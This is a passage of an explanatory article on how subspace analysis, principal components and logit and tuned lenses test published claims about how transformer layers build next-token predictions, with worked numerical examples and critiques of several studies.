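# Subspace analysis of transformer representations as a test of claims about how predictions are built

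## How a hidden state becomes a prediction, and what it means to project it onto a subspace

Subspace analysis is a family of methods for studying what happens inside a language model. A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which apply a few dozen layers in sequence and produce long lists of numbers between layers. Researchers have claimed that the prediction forms in stages, for instance that early layers gather context, middle layers produce candidate tokens and late layers refine the choice. Subspace analysis tests such a claim by treating each list of numbers as a vector, keeping only the part that lies along a few chosen directions, and checking whether that part behaves as it should if the claim is true.

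This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, and is older than transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), mentions that Elman used principal component analysis in 1991 to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network from word to word through a sentence.

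### From hidden state to probabilities

A transformer keeps one vector of d numbers for each token position, where d ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as the embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A hidden state is the value of this sum at one position after a given layer.

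A layer makes two additions. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, in current language models only from earlier ones. The feed-forward part (also called the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. With hₗ for the hidden state after layer ℓ:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + feed-forwardₗ

In this equation, the last hidden state is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers, so a layer can remove earlier content only by adding its negative.

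The model turns that last state into a prediction in three steps. First, a final normalisation, LN, subtracts the mean of the d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation to standardise the vector's size, and rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. (Many recent models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square.) The model then multiplies the normalised state by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalised state, so the vector of logits is W·LN(h). Finally, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

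Softmax has a property that matters for everything geometric. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens a and b depends only on the difference between their logits:

p(a) / p(b) = exp( (w_a − w_b) · LN(h) )

Here w_a and w_b are the rows of W for the two tokens. The choice between these tokens depends only on the hidden state's component along a single direction, w_a − w_b.

The normalisation complicates the formulas, and much of the literature leaves it out. Elhage and colleagues fold it into the neighbouring weights, since for a given input it amounts to a fixed linear map and a rescaling. This is harmless when comparing contributions within the same hidden state, but not when removing part of the state, because that also changes the divisor.

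### Projecting onto a subspace

Subspace analysis works with directions rather than individual coordinates because nothing in the architecture gives a single coordinate a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and have a model with exactly the same behaviour. The parts of the model do, however, work in restricted regions of the space. A single attention head often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and unembeddings of large models were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions.

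A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few directions. One direction spans a line, two span a plane, k span a k-dimensional subspace. Take k directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Then Vᵀh lists the coordinates of h along those directions, and multiplying by V turns the k coordinates back into a vector of d numbers. The two steps together are the projector

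P = VVᵀ

and Ph, the projection of h, is the point of the subspace nearest to h. The remainder, (I − P)h, lies in the orthogonal complement, the set of all vectors at right angles to the subspace. (I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is.) Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖h‖² = ‖Ph‖² + ‖(I − P)h‖², so it makes sense to speak of the share of a vector's squared length that a projection keeps.

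A share means little unless we know what share an arbitrary subspace would keep. Let u be a unit vector in a random direction, with every direction equally likely. By symmetry, the average of uuᵀ is I/d. The projection keeps uᵀPu of the squared length, which averages to the trace of P (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by d. The trace of a projector onto k dimensions is k, so the chance level is k/d. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a 41-dimensional subspace keeps on average about 1% of a random vector's squared length, and a 2,048-dimensional one keeps half. Keeping 1% of the squared length means keeping 10% of the length, so a result reported as a length or a cosine has to be compared with a higher chance level.

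The k/d baseline is weak because real hidden states do not point in all directions equally. If a few directions hold most of their length, any subspace containing those directions will keep most of that length. The baseline is also valid only if the analyst chose the subspace without looking at the vectors. A subspace chosen to fit the data will beat k/d on that data, whatever the data are.

Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about a hundred feed-forward neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, and the later layers contain as many again. All these neurons pass information through the same d dimensions, so each kind of information is unlikely to have a subspace to itself, and a direction that carries one kind may well carry others.

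### Principal components, singular directions and the angles between subspaces

Principal component analysis (PCA) derives its directions from data. After collecting hidden states from many texts and subtracting their mean, one defines the first principal component, PC1, as the direction along which the centred states vary most. PC2 is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to PC1, and each later component is chosen the same way, at right angles to all earlier ones. These components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ranked by eigenvalue, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. No k-dimensional subspace reconstructs the centred states with a smaller squared error than the one spanned by the top k components.

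Without centring, PCA ranks directions by average squared length instead of variance, and when the mean is large, the leading direction mostly points towards the mean. A 2026 blog post, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, deliberately skips centring when it runs PCA on GPT-2 and LLaMA, so that the origin keeps its place in the plots. It also often leaves out the first token of each text, where massive activations (a few extremely large coordinates) would outweigh everything else.

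Singular value decomposition (SVD) takes apart a matrix. Any matrix M can be written as

M = USVᵀ

where the columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Multiply M by its i-th input direction and the result is the i-th output direction stretched by sᵢ. The top singular directions are the ones the matrix amplifies most.

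PCA and the SVD of a weight matrix are easy to confuse, partly because software often computes PCA by running an SVD on the table of centred hidden states. PCA describes activations, so its results depend on the input texts. The SVD of a weight matrix is computed from the weights alone, without any text. It gives the directions the matrix would amplify if a hidden state pointed that way, but doesn't show whether any hidden state does.

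Principal angles measure how far apart two k-dimensional subspaces are, such as those a method finds at neighbouring layers. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each of the remaining k − 1 angles is defined the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If all the angles are zero, the subspaces coincide, and if all are 90 degrees, they are perpendicular. If the columns of Q_A are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one subspace, and the columns of Q_B do the same for the other, the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the angles.

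Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, use the average of these cosines as a similarity score between layers, from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Two unrelated random subspaces also score above 0. Their average squared cosine is again k/d, but their average cosine is higher because squaring shrinks any number between 0 and 1. In high dimensions, the average cosine is about 0.27 when k is a tenth of d and about 0.64 when k is half of d, so a score of 0.6 between two subspaces that each span half the dimensions would not indicate any meaningful similarity.

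### A large component need not matter to the choice

Suppose a hidden state has only three coordinates, (10, 1, 0.2), and the unembedding vectors of two tokens a and b differ by (0, 0, 5). If we ignore normalisation for now, the logits differ by 0.2 × 5 = 1, so token a is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as token b, which is odds of about 73 to 27.

Projecting the state onto the first two coordinates gives (10, 1, 0), which keeps 101 of the original squared length of 101.04. That is 99.96%, against a chance level of two thirds. But the projection also reduces the logit difference to zero, which changes the probabilities of the two tokens from 73/27 to 50/50. Projecting onto the third coordinate instead keeps only 0.04% of the squared length and leaves the odds between the tokens unchanged.

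The same thing happens with variance. If the three coordinates vary independently over many texts, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.2, PCA ranks them in that order, and the first two components hold 99.96% of the variance. An SVD of the readout, here the single row (0, 0, 5), instead ranks the third coordinate first, with a singular value of 5, and gives the other two zero.

Restoring the normalisation divides the state by its root mean square, about 5.8, which reduces the logit difference to 0.17 and makes the odds 54 to 46. Deleting the first coordinate before normalising lowers the root mean square to 0.59, so the logit difference rises to 1.7 and the odds become 85 to 15, even though w_a − w_b is zero in that coordinate. A large component can thus affect how confident the prediction is without favouring either token.

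In trained networks too, a feature's share of the variance can differ from its importance to the output. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network whose last layer must output two yes-or-no features of the input, one easy to compute and one hard. The last layer's task is the same for both, but in the layer just before it, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. Keeping only the largest principal components could easily discard the hard feature, which the output needs just as much. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the problem extends beyond PCA to other methods that minimise squared reconstruction error, such as sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few active units.

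PCA has a mixed record in language models. Barez and colleagues cite a benchmark on which it did worse than most of the alternatives, both at detecting concepts in activations and at using them to steer the model, though it beat sparse autoencoders in some tests of where information is located. Large components can matter, but their size alone doesn't show whether they do.

### Reading a prediction out of an intermediate layer

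One can also start from the prediction and work back to the directions it needs. The simplest way is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to a hidden state from the middle of the network:

LogitLens(hₗ) = W · LN(hₗ)

The logit lens is reasonable because the final state equals hₗ plus the outputs of all later layers. The lens sets those later outputs to zero and gives a full probability distribution at every layer, as if the model had stopped there.

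The logit lens gives sensible-looking results on GPT-2 but much worse ones on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often just the input token. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the logit lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averaged final output. The two were 4 to 5 bits apart in most layers. By the same measure, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits, despite their very different sizes.

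They suggest two causes. The outputs of the later layers do not average to zero, so dropping them shifts the result in a systematic way. And the directions that carry a given piece of information change with depth, which they call representational drift, so that the unembedding looks for things in the wrong place. The tuned lens has a term for each:

TunedLens(hₗ) = W · LN(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The vector bₗ replaces the missing average, and the d × d matrix Aₗ accounts for the change of directions. Each layer has its own Aₗ and bₗ, while W is unchanged. Training starts from the logit lens, with Aₗ equal to the identity and bₗ equal to zero. It then adjusts both to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the lens's output and the model's final output. Lombardo and colleagues write the same map as (I + Aₗ)hₗ + bₗ, so their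 Aₗ is only the correction to the logit lens, and its singular directions are not those of the whole map.

Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final answer, a good score at layer 5 means that an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) can predict that answer from the layer 5 state. It doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer by that layer, or that later layers use the same information. Barez and colleagues make this point about both lenses, and add that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps of a computation more than the logit lens does.

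### What a claim about stages has to commit to

These tools should be able to test claims such as "the middle layers narrow down a set of candidates", but almost any result would fit that claim as it is worded. Similar subspaces at neighbouring layers could be taken to mean that the layers are working on the same candidates, and different subspaces that the layers are discarding some.

A testable version of the claim must specify the subspace, the layers and the result that would count against it before anyone runs the analysis. For example, the test could use the ten tokens that a 32-layer model with 4,096 dimensions ends up ranking highest at some position. The differences between their unembedding vectors span a nine-dimensional subspace. The claim might be that updates from layers 10 to 20 have a larger share of their squared length in this subspace than updates from other layers do,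 and a larger share than the 9/4,096, or 0.22%, expected by chance. Ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary make a stricter control than nine random directions, because unembedding vectors tend to be concentrated in certain directions. A share no higher than the control's would count against the claim, and so would the same share at every layer.

Even a success there would show only the direction of the updates. Belrose and colleagues hold that an interpretation should also predict the effects of intervening on the model. To test that here, one would remove the nine-dimensional part of the updates and check whether the ranking among the ten candidates worsens more than it does when the control subspace is removed.

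Because representations can drift between layers, the analyst has to specify the readout, k and the range of layers before running the test. Otherwise, if the test fails, a defender of the claim can reply that layers 10 to 20 hold their candidates in different directions from the final layer, so the unembedding was the wrong readout. The defender may be right, but the analyst should then have chosen the tuned lens, or some other map, from the start. If all three choices can be revised afterwards, some combination will nearly always give the expected shape.

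## What has been claimed about how a prediction is built across layers

Researchers have described how a prediction is built in two main ways. In the first, called iterative inference, every layer moves the same next-token distribution a little closer to its final form. In the second, particular layers or components perform different functions, and their order matters. The claims below combine the two views in different proportions, and they partly conflict because the researchers read hidden states with different lenses.

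### Feed-forward layers as sums of fixed vectors

The feed-forward part of a layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function f between them. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, treat the first matrix as a set of vectors kᵢ, the keys, and the second as an equal number of vectors vᵢ, the values. The output for a hidden state x is then

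feed-forward(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The value vectors are the same for every text. The coefficients mᵢ depend on the input, and only a few of them are large at any one position.

The unembedding W is linear, so if we leave out the final normalisation, each value vector makes its own contribution to the logits:

W(x + Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ) = Wx + Σᵢ mᵢWvᵢ

Each product Wvᵢ is a fixed list of scores, one per vocabulary token, which mᵢ scales. Adding mᵢvᵢ multiplies the odds of token a against token b by exp(mᵢ(w_a − w_b) · vᵢ). Geva and colleagues report that their findings also hold with the normalisation included.

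To test whether these scores mean anything, they sampled ten value vectors per layer from two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and named any pattern shared by at least four tokens. One GPT-2 vector, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" among its top tokens. The students assigned 55.1% of the top tokens to a pattern in WikiLM and about 37% in GPT-2, compared with 22.7% and 16% for random vectors.

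The random vectors show how easily people find patterns in lists of words, but the gap between real and random vectors is wider than these totals suggest. In GPT-2, the students assigned 24.9% of the real vectors' tokens to a pattern of meaning, against 4% for the random ones. In WikiLM, they found no patterns of meaning or grammar in the random vectors, only names, which fill much of that model's vocabulary. The control could still have been stricter. The random vectors matched the mean and standard deviation of the real ones, but apparently not the correlations between coordinates. Random vectors confined to the same favoured directions as the real ones might have produced more patterns.

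The complete output of a layer is much harder to interpret than its parts. When Geva and colleagues applied the same procedure to complete feed-forward outputs and excluded patterns of function words and punctuation, the share of tokens with a pattern fell to 19.7% in WikiLM and 11.8% in GPT-2, no better than for random vectors. The complete output is what the layer adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 has 3,072 value vectors per layer in a space of 768 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another, and some may cancel what another adds in a given direction. A statement that a layer promotes drinks therefore describes the contribution of one value vector to a large sum, which may differ from the effect of the whole layer.

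Geva and colleagues also asked whether a token becomes the top prediction because updates raise its score or because they lower the scores of other tokens. For 2,000 text samples, they took the ten largest terms mᵢvᵢ in each layer of each model, this time using a 24-layer GPT-2. In GPT-2, when an update moved the final prediction into first place for good, these terms gave that token an average score of 1.3. When a leading candidate fell furthest, they gave it an average score of 0.1, so it seems to have lost its place mostly because other tokens rose. In WikiLM, both averages were within about 0.01 of zero, and the evidence that updates work by raising scores comes from the largest single scores, which were 1.2 for tokens that moved into first place and 0.5 for those that fell.

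Geva and colleagues increased the weight of ten value vectors in GPT-2 and reduced the toxicity of its output by almost half. This result gives some independent support for interpreting value vectors through their top tokens.

### Four stages between the embedding and the output

A more ambitious claim assigns different jobs to different depths. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose four stages:

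1. Detokenization: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the next layers build up features of the text, such as the sense in which a word appears, while making little progress towards the next token.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the middle of the model, many neurons together turn these features into plausible next tokens.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers suppress features that are no longer useful and narrow the distribution.

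The NeurIPS version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) renames the fourth stage "residual calibration" and presents the scheme as a hypothesis, whereas the preprint's abstract called it a framework. The new name can also cover entropy neurons (discussed again with the output matrix), which change the model's confidence with little effect on the ranking of tokens.

The proposal grew out of experiments on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models in which Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, measured as the fraction of positions where the highest-ranked token matched the intact model's. At the low end, one intervention therefore changed more than a quarter of the top predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some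 of their operations can happen in either order. However, deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions of every model and left the probability spread over very many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the same in some models, though not in GPT-2.

Any residual network with many small updates would show some of this robustness, because removing one update leaves most of the sum in place. The deletions distinguish the ends of the model from the middle but don't divide the middle into two stages. Lad and colleagues base that division on other measurements, most of them on 16 models from five families with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

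The evidence for detokenization is that attention in early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens and spreads out later. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 connects the last token of a long word such as "refurbishments" to the word's first token, and it shows no such pattern on unrelated tokens. (A test of this stage from the weights alone comes with the singular directions of weights.)

To study feature engineering, Lad and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input, to detect whether a word such as "bank" had the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but the effect is small, with plotted accuracies between roughly 50 and 65% on a yes-or-no question. In the early and middle layers, the logit lens gave high-entropy distributions, with probability spread over many tokens. They conclude that the features are present by then but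 do not yet contribute to a confident prediction. This conclusion holds only if the logit lens can detect a prediction at that depth.

From about mid-depth, the entropy of the logit lens's output and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the final prediction both fall steadily. (One sentence in the preprint describes the divergence as low in the early layers, which doesn't fit this account and is probably a slip.) Counts of two kinds of neuron support the same boundary. Lad and colleagues examined how the scores Wvᵢ are distributed over the vocabulary, where vᵢ is a neuron's output vector, the value vector in the decomposition above. A prediction neuron gives a few tokens much higher scores than the rest, and a suppression neuron gives a few tokens much lower scores. Prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth. In the last few layers,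 suppression neurons outnumber them.

One test of the sharpening stage was to run each layer in a five-layer block twice in a row. Repeating layers from the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the final prediction, and repeating those at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark results. This is consistent with sharpening, but it doesn't show that suppression is the cause, because late layers that only raised the leading token's logit would also lower the entropy.

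Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between stages approximate, allow that one layer may take part in several stages, and note that the trends are averages that individual tokens may not follow. These concessions are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute, because a layer that seems to perform the wrong function for its stage could always be said to belong to two stages.

### Frequent tokens in the first layers

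In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) find candidate tokens as early as the first layer. In their "guess-then-refine" account, the candidates in early layers are common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and sorted each model's vocabulary by token frequency.

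In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens make up more than 75% of the lens's top predictions after the first layer but only about 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions differ from the model's final prediction. When the first layer's top token is not among the hundred most common, it nearly always changes by the final prediction.

There is an obvious objection to calling these tokens guesses by the model. Suppose that an early hidden state contained no information about the next token. The best that a lens could then do is return one fixed distribution q for every text. With p for the model's final distribution, which varies from text to text, and p̄ for its average, the training loss is

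E[KL(p ‖ q)] = E[Σ p log p] − Σ p̄ log q

where the sums run over the vocabulary. The lens affects only the last term, which is smallest when q = p̄. A well-trained lens on an empty state would therefore return something close to the average final prediction, with the commonest tokens at the top. The tuned lens's constant vector bₗ can supply much of this by itself.

The first-layer states of Pythia-6.9B contain some information. If they contained none, the lens would output a fixed distribution q, and the same token would always rank first. The states contain the current token. A lens that could decode little else from them would learn each token's usual continuations, such as "the" after "of", which are often very common tokens.

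Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the lens could be biased and give three replies. One is that a bias from training should appear at every depth, because each layer's lens is trained on the same objective, yet common tokens dominate the lens's predictions only in the early layers. This is evidence against a lens that prefers common tokens regardless of its input, but not against one that predicts them when the hidden state contains little useful information, which would happen mainly in the early layers.

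They also averaged the lens's probabilities over many passages, found that common tokens received about as much probability as in the final output, and concluded that the lens doesn't inflate these tokens' probabilities. However, p̄ is by definition the average final output, so a lens that always output p̄ would pass this check perfectly.

Their third reply is stronger. They trained a new lens in which the token "the" had a thousandth of its normal weight in the loss. A lens that gave the same output for every input, and could adjust that output freely, should then lower the probability of "the" about a thousandfold. But "the" remained the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. This is evidence that the hidden states favour "the" in some way, but the result is shown for Pythia-6.9B and covers only one token. The other nine of the ten most common tokens kept their full weight.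 The lens's output also passes through the model's fixed unembedding, so the lens may not be able to lower the probability of "the" without lowering that of similar tokens.

None of these checks tests what the lens outputs when given an uninformative state. A direct check would replace each early state with the average state of its layer and apply the lens to that. Even this would not show whether later layers use the early candidates, as "refine" implies they do.

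Gupta and colleagues studied the middle of the model using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test with answers A to D, and sentences from SST, a dataset where the answer is "positive" or "negative". According to the tuned lens, the valid answers reach the top ranks within the first half of the layers, and the choice between them happens afterwards. They also have evidence from activation patching, which doesn't depend on a lens. While a model processed an MMLU question, they replaced the hidden state at the answer position with the state from the same layer on an SST sentence. The model still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched past a certain depth.

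The depth of this switch matched the layer where the tuned lens first ranked only valid answers at the top, except in Llama3-8B, where "neutral" and lower-case letters also ranked high and delayed the lens's estimate. The match supports using the tuned lens as a guide to the middle layers. The patching also shows when the state at the answer position starts to determine which kind of answer the model gives. It provides little evidence about the first layers. Later layers can still gather the right options from the rest of the question, so an early patch would have no lasting effect whether the state held provisional candidates or none.

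In Pythia-6.9B, determiners such as "the" become the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. A lens that returned "the" by default would produce much of this difference, because it would be right from the start whenever the final prediction was "the". It is harder to explain in this way why, in correct three-token factual answers, the first token becomes the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. For example, "City" needs little further computation once "New York" is in place.

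### Whether the second half computes anything new

If later layers only refine the prediction, extra depth may add little. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. Most of their measurements used ten examples from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

They first compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the state it is added to. This ratio is fairly steady in the first half of the layers, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers. The angle between update and state also changes near the middle. For most of the first half, updates point partly against the existing state, as if erasing something, and in the second half they point partly along it. These measurements can mislead, because even a short update may determine which of two tokens the model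 predicts, and when an update erases one feature while writing another, the angle reflects only the erasure.

Csordás and colleagues provided firmer evidence by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the updates of all later layers changed. They kept the largest change over all positions and prompts to catch even rare dependencies. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected the layers after it, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers. The effect on the output was about the same in both cases. The late layers therefore seem to contribute to the prediction without building much on one another.

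In a variation, they skipped a layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect there, except for a few layers at the very top. If late layers produced intermediate results that the model could reuse for later words, skipping them should have affected those words. Evidence from the logit lens is consistent with this, since its top five tokens start to resemble the model's final top five at about the depth where the influence on later positions fades.

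They also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers, since a model that solved problems step by step through its layers would be expected to carry out later steps in deeper layers. An average of layer positions, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens, did not increase with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of steps in questions that chain several facts. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the state of a single token in a problem with an uninformative average affected the answer up to about the middle of the model and hardly at all beyond it. In arithmetic problems, the tokens needed for later steps did not stay important through more layers than those needed for earlier steps.

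For their last test, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of a smaller Qwen model to each layer of a deeper one trained independently. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seems to spread similar computations over more layers. The stages that Lad and colleagues describe also occur at similar relative depths in models with different numbers of layers. But if the fit minimises squared error, it could miss a computation that only the deeper model performs and that takes up a small component of the hidden states.

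The experiments support the claim that late layers rarely produce results for other layers or later positions to use, at least on the maths problems that supply most of the data. Summarizing this as "nothing new" is too strong, because the late layers matter for the current token and choosing between four answers is also a computation.

### Where the claims conflict

The clearest disagreement is about the layers before the middle. Lad and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both analysed Pythia-6.9B. The early layers show little progress towards a prediction under the logit lens, but show candidates from the start under the tuned lens. Gupta and colleagues ran both lenses on the same kind of text and found that the logit lens's early predictions are mostly tokens outside the thousand most common. Tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top thousand, so choosing tokens arbitrarily would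 give roughly the same result.

Both measurements can be correct. The early states may hold candidates in directions that the unembedding doesn't read, so the logit lens misses them and the feature engineering stage is partly an artifact of that lens. Or the states may hold little more than the current token, and the tuned lens supplies the common continuations. To choose between these explanations, we need to know which directions a trained lens uses and whether the model also uses them. Lombardo and colleagues, whose three geometric phases belong with the trained readouts, study the first question.

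The two studies that multiply neurons' output vectors by the unembedding also seem to disagree, but they use different criteria. Geva and colleagues found recognisable groups of tokens at every depth, and their human annotators needed only four related words among a neuron's top 30 to identify a group. Lad and colleagues found hardly any prediction neurons before the midpoint, but they counted only neurons that raise a few tokens far above the rest of the vocabulary. Early neurons could well have related words among their top 30 without strongly affecting any of them.

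The conflict over promotion and suppression is partly a matter of definition. Only differences between logits affect the prediction, so raising one token's logit by 1 has the same effect as lowering all the others by 1. A token with a positive score can even become less probable if other tokens gain more. Lad and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by centring the unembedding, which makes scores relative to the average token. Geva and colleagues report the signs of uncentred scores. The studies also differ in that Lad and colleagues count the neurons in a layer, while Geva and colleagues count the strongest updates on actual text. A final layer could have many suppression neurons and still make its strongest updates by promotion, through a few very active neurons.

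The table restates each paper's claim as a prediction about subspaces fixed in advance. None of the papers states its claim this way, and other versions are possible. "Candidate subspace" and "control" refer to the earlier example with the ten top-ranked tokens and ten random ones.

| Claim | Subspace prediction | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors raise related tokens (Geva and colleagues) | The largest scores in Wvᵢ belong to related tokens more often than for random vectors with the same covariance | Covariance-matched random vectors give as many related groups, or removing a value vector's direction leaves its top tokens as probable as before |
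| Early layers combine tokens into words (Lad and colleagues) | The directions that early attention heads read separate tokens of one word from unrelated neighbours, and do so better than those of later heads | Later heads or random directions separate them equally well |
| The next layers build features without predicting (Lad and colleagues) | Updates before mid-depth have no larger share in the candidate subspace than in the control | The share is already well above the control, including after a correction for directions that drift with depth |
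| Later layers assemble a prediction (Lad and colleagues) | From mid-depth, the updates' share in the candidate subspace rises above the control | The share stays flat, or rises equally for random tokens |
| The last layers sharpen the distribution (Lad and colleagues) | Late updates mostly widen existing logit gaps or change the size of the normalised logits, and rarely reverse the order of the candidates | Removing late updates changes the winner often but the entropy very little |
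| Early layers guess common tokens and later layers refine the guess (Gupta and colleagues) | Early states vary along directions that raise common tokens, and later updates act on those directions | The lens gives the same tokens for an average state, and removing the directions leaves the final prediction unchanged |
| The second half refines the current prediction only (Csordás and colleagues) | Late updates matter through the directions that the unembedding reads, and later layers make little use of the rest | Removing the rest of the late updates strongly changes later layers or the predictions for later tokens |

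## Subspaces found by trained readouts

After the first layer of a model, a tuned lens often ranks the model's eventual top token first, while the logit lens almost never does. The tuned lens must be using information that the unembedding can't read directly. Lombardo and colleagues tried to locate this information at every layer, and concluded that a prediction forms in three geometric phases. The boundaries of these phases come from angles between subspaces, unlike those of the four stages or guess-then-refine.

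### From a lens to a subspace

Lombardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens for every layer of eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models belong to two families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2, and the training text was 226 million tokens of web pages, scientific articles and code. They then split each lens's correction matrix, the Aₗ in (I + Aₗ)hₗ + bₗ, into singular directions:

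Aₗ = UₗΣₗVₗᵀ

The first k columns of Vₗ, the input directions that the correction amplifies most, span the readout subspace of layer ℓ.

A larger k keeps more of the correction but makes all layers look more alike, since at k = d every subspace is the whole space. Lombardo and colleagues computed subspaces for eight values of k between 1% and 50% of d. They used 5%, 10% and 15% to locate the phases and kept the other values as a check.

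They expect a few directions to be enough because of their earlier work on low-rank lenses, whose correction matrix can act on only a limited number of input directions. They report that such lenses perform as well as full ones with 3–6% of the d directions, or 3–10% according to another passage. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 120 to 410 directions.

Readout subspace similarity is the mean cosine of the principal angles between the readout subspaces of two neighbouring layers. It rises over the early layers, stays nearly level and then falls.

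They smoothed this curve, cut it at the middle layer and drew a straight line between the endpoints of each half. The point on each half farthest from its line is a breakpoint, and the two breakpoints divide the model into three phases.

### The three phases

The names of the phases are interpretations of the measurements in the table, which are averaged over held-out text. In "seeding multiplexing", the early layers write a set of candidate tokens into the residual stream in superposition (in overlapping directions). In "hoisting overriding", the middle layers raise one candidate above the others. In "focal convergence", the last layers write that candidate in a form that the unembedding can read.

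| | Seeding multiplexing | Hoisting overriding | Focal convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of depth (mean ± spread over models) | 19.8% ± 6.9 | 59.0% ± 12.4 | 21.2% ± 8.6 |
| Similarity of neighbouring readout subspaces | Rises | Nearly level | Falls |
| Logit lens ranks the final token first | About 1% of positions | 3–10% | 30–50% |
| Effective rank of hidden states | Rises to its peak | Steady in 7 of 8 models | Roughly constant |
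| Effective rank of updates | Rises | Highest, in all 8 models | Falls in 7 of 8 |
| Absolute cosine between update and state | Low | Lowest, in 7 of 8 models | Highest, in all 8 |

Effective rank measures roughly how many dimensions a set of vectors fills. In the last phase, the updates fill fewer dimensions while their length increases up to tenfold, so most of what the final layers add lies along a few directions.

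The tuned lens's own hit rate, the share of positions where its top token is the model's final one, rises steadily and reaches about 56% in the second phase. Its starting value is less clear, because the paper gives about 20% in the abstract and introduction but 28–33% at layer 1 in the results. In the abstract, the rate reaches 35% by the end of the first phase. The early layers therefore add a good deal if the rate starts at 20%, but almost nothing that the lens can detect if it starts at 33%, in which case most of the "seeding" has already happened in the first layer.

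Lombardo and colleagues also compared models of different depth. For each additional layer in a Qwen2.5 model, the first phase grows by 0.11 layers and the second by 0.89, while the third stays the same length. In OLMo2, the three phases grow by 0.26, 0.62 and 0.11 layers. They conclude that deeper models use their extra layers mostly to decide between candidates.

### What the correction matrix leaves out

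The readout subspace contains the directions along which the lens changes the state most. The prediction need not lie there, as a state with two coordinates, x and y, can show. Suppose that y determines the choice between tokens a and b, while x is left over from earlier processing and later layers will remove it. Suppose also that the unembedding vectors of a and b differ by (1, 1). The logit lens then computes x + y, when the right answer is y. A tuned lens can correct this by deleting x:

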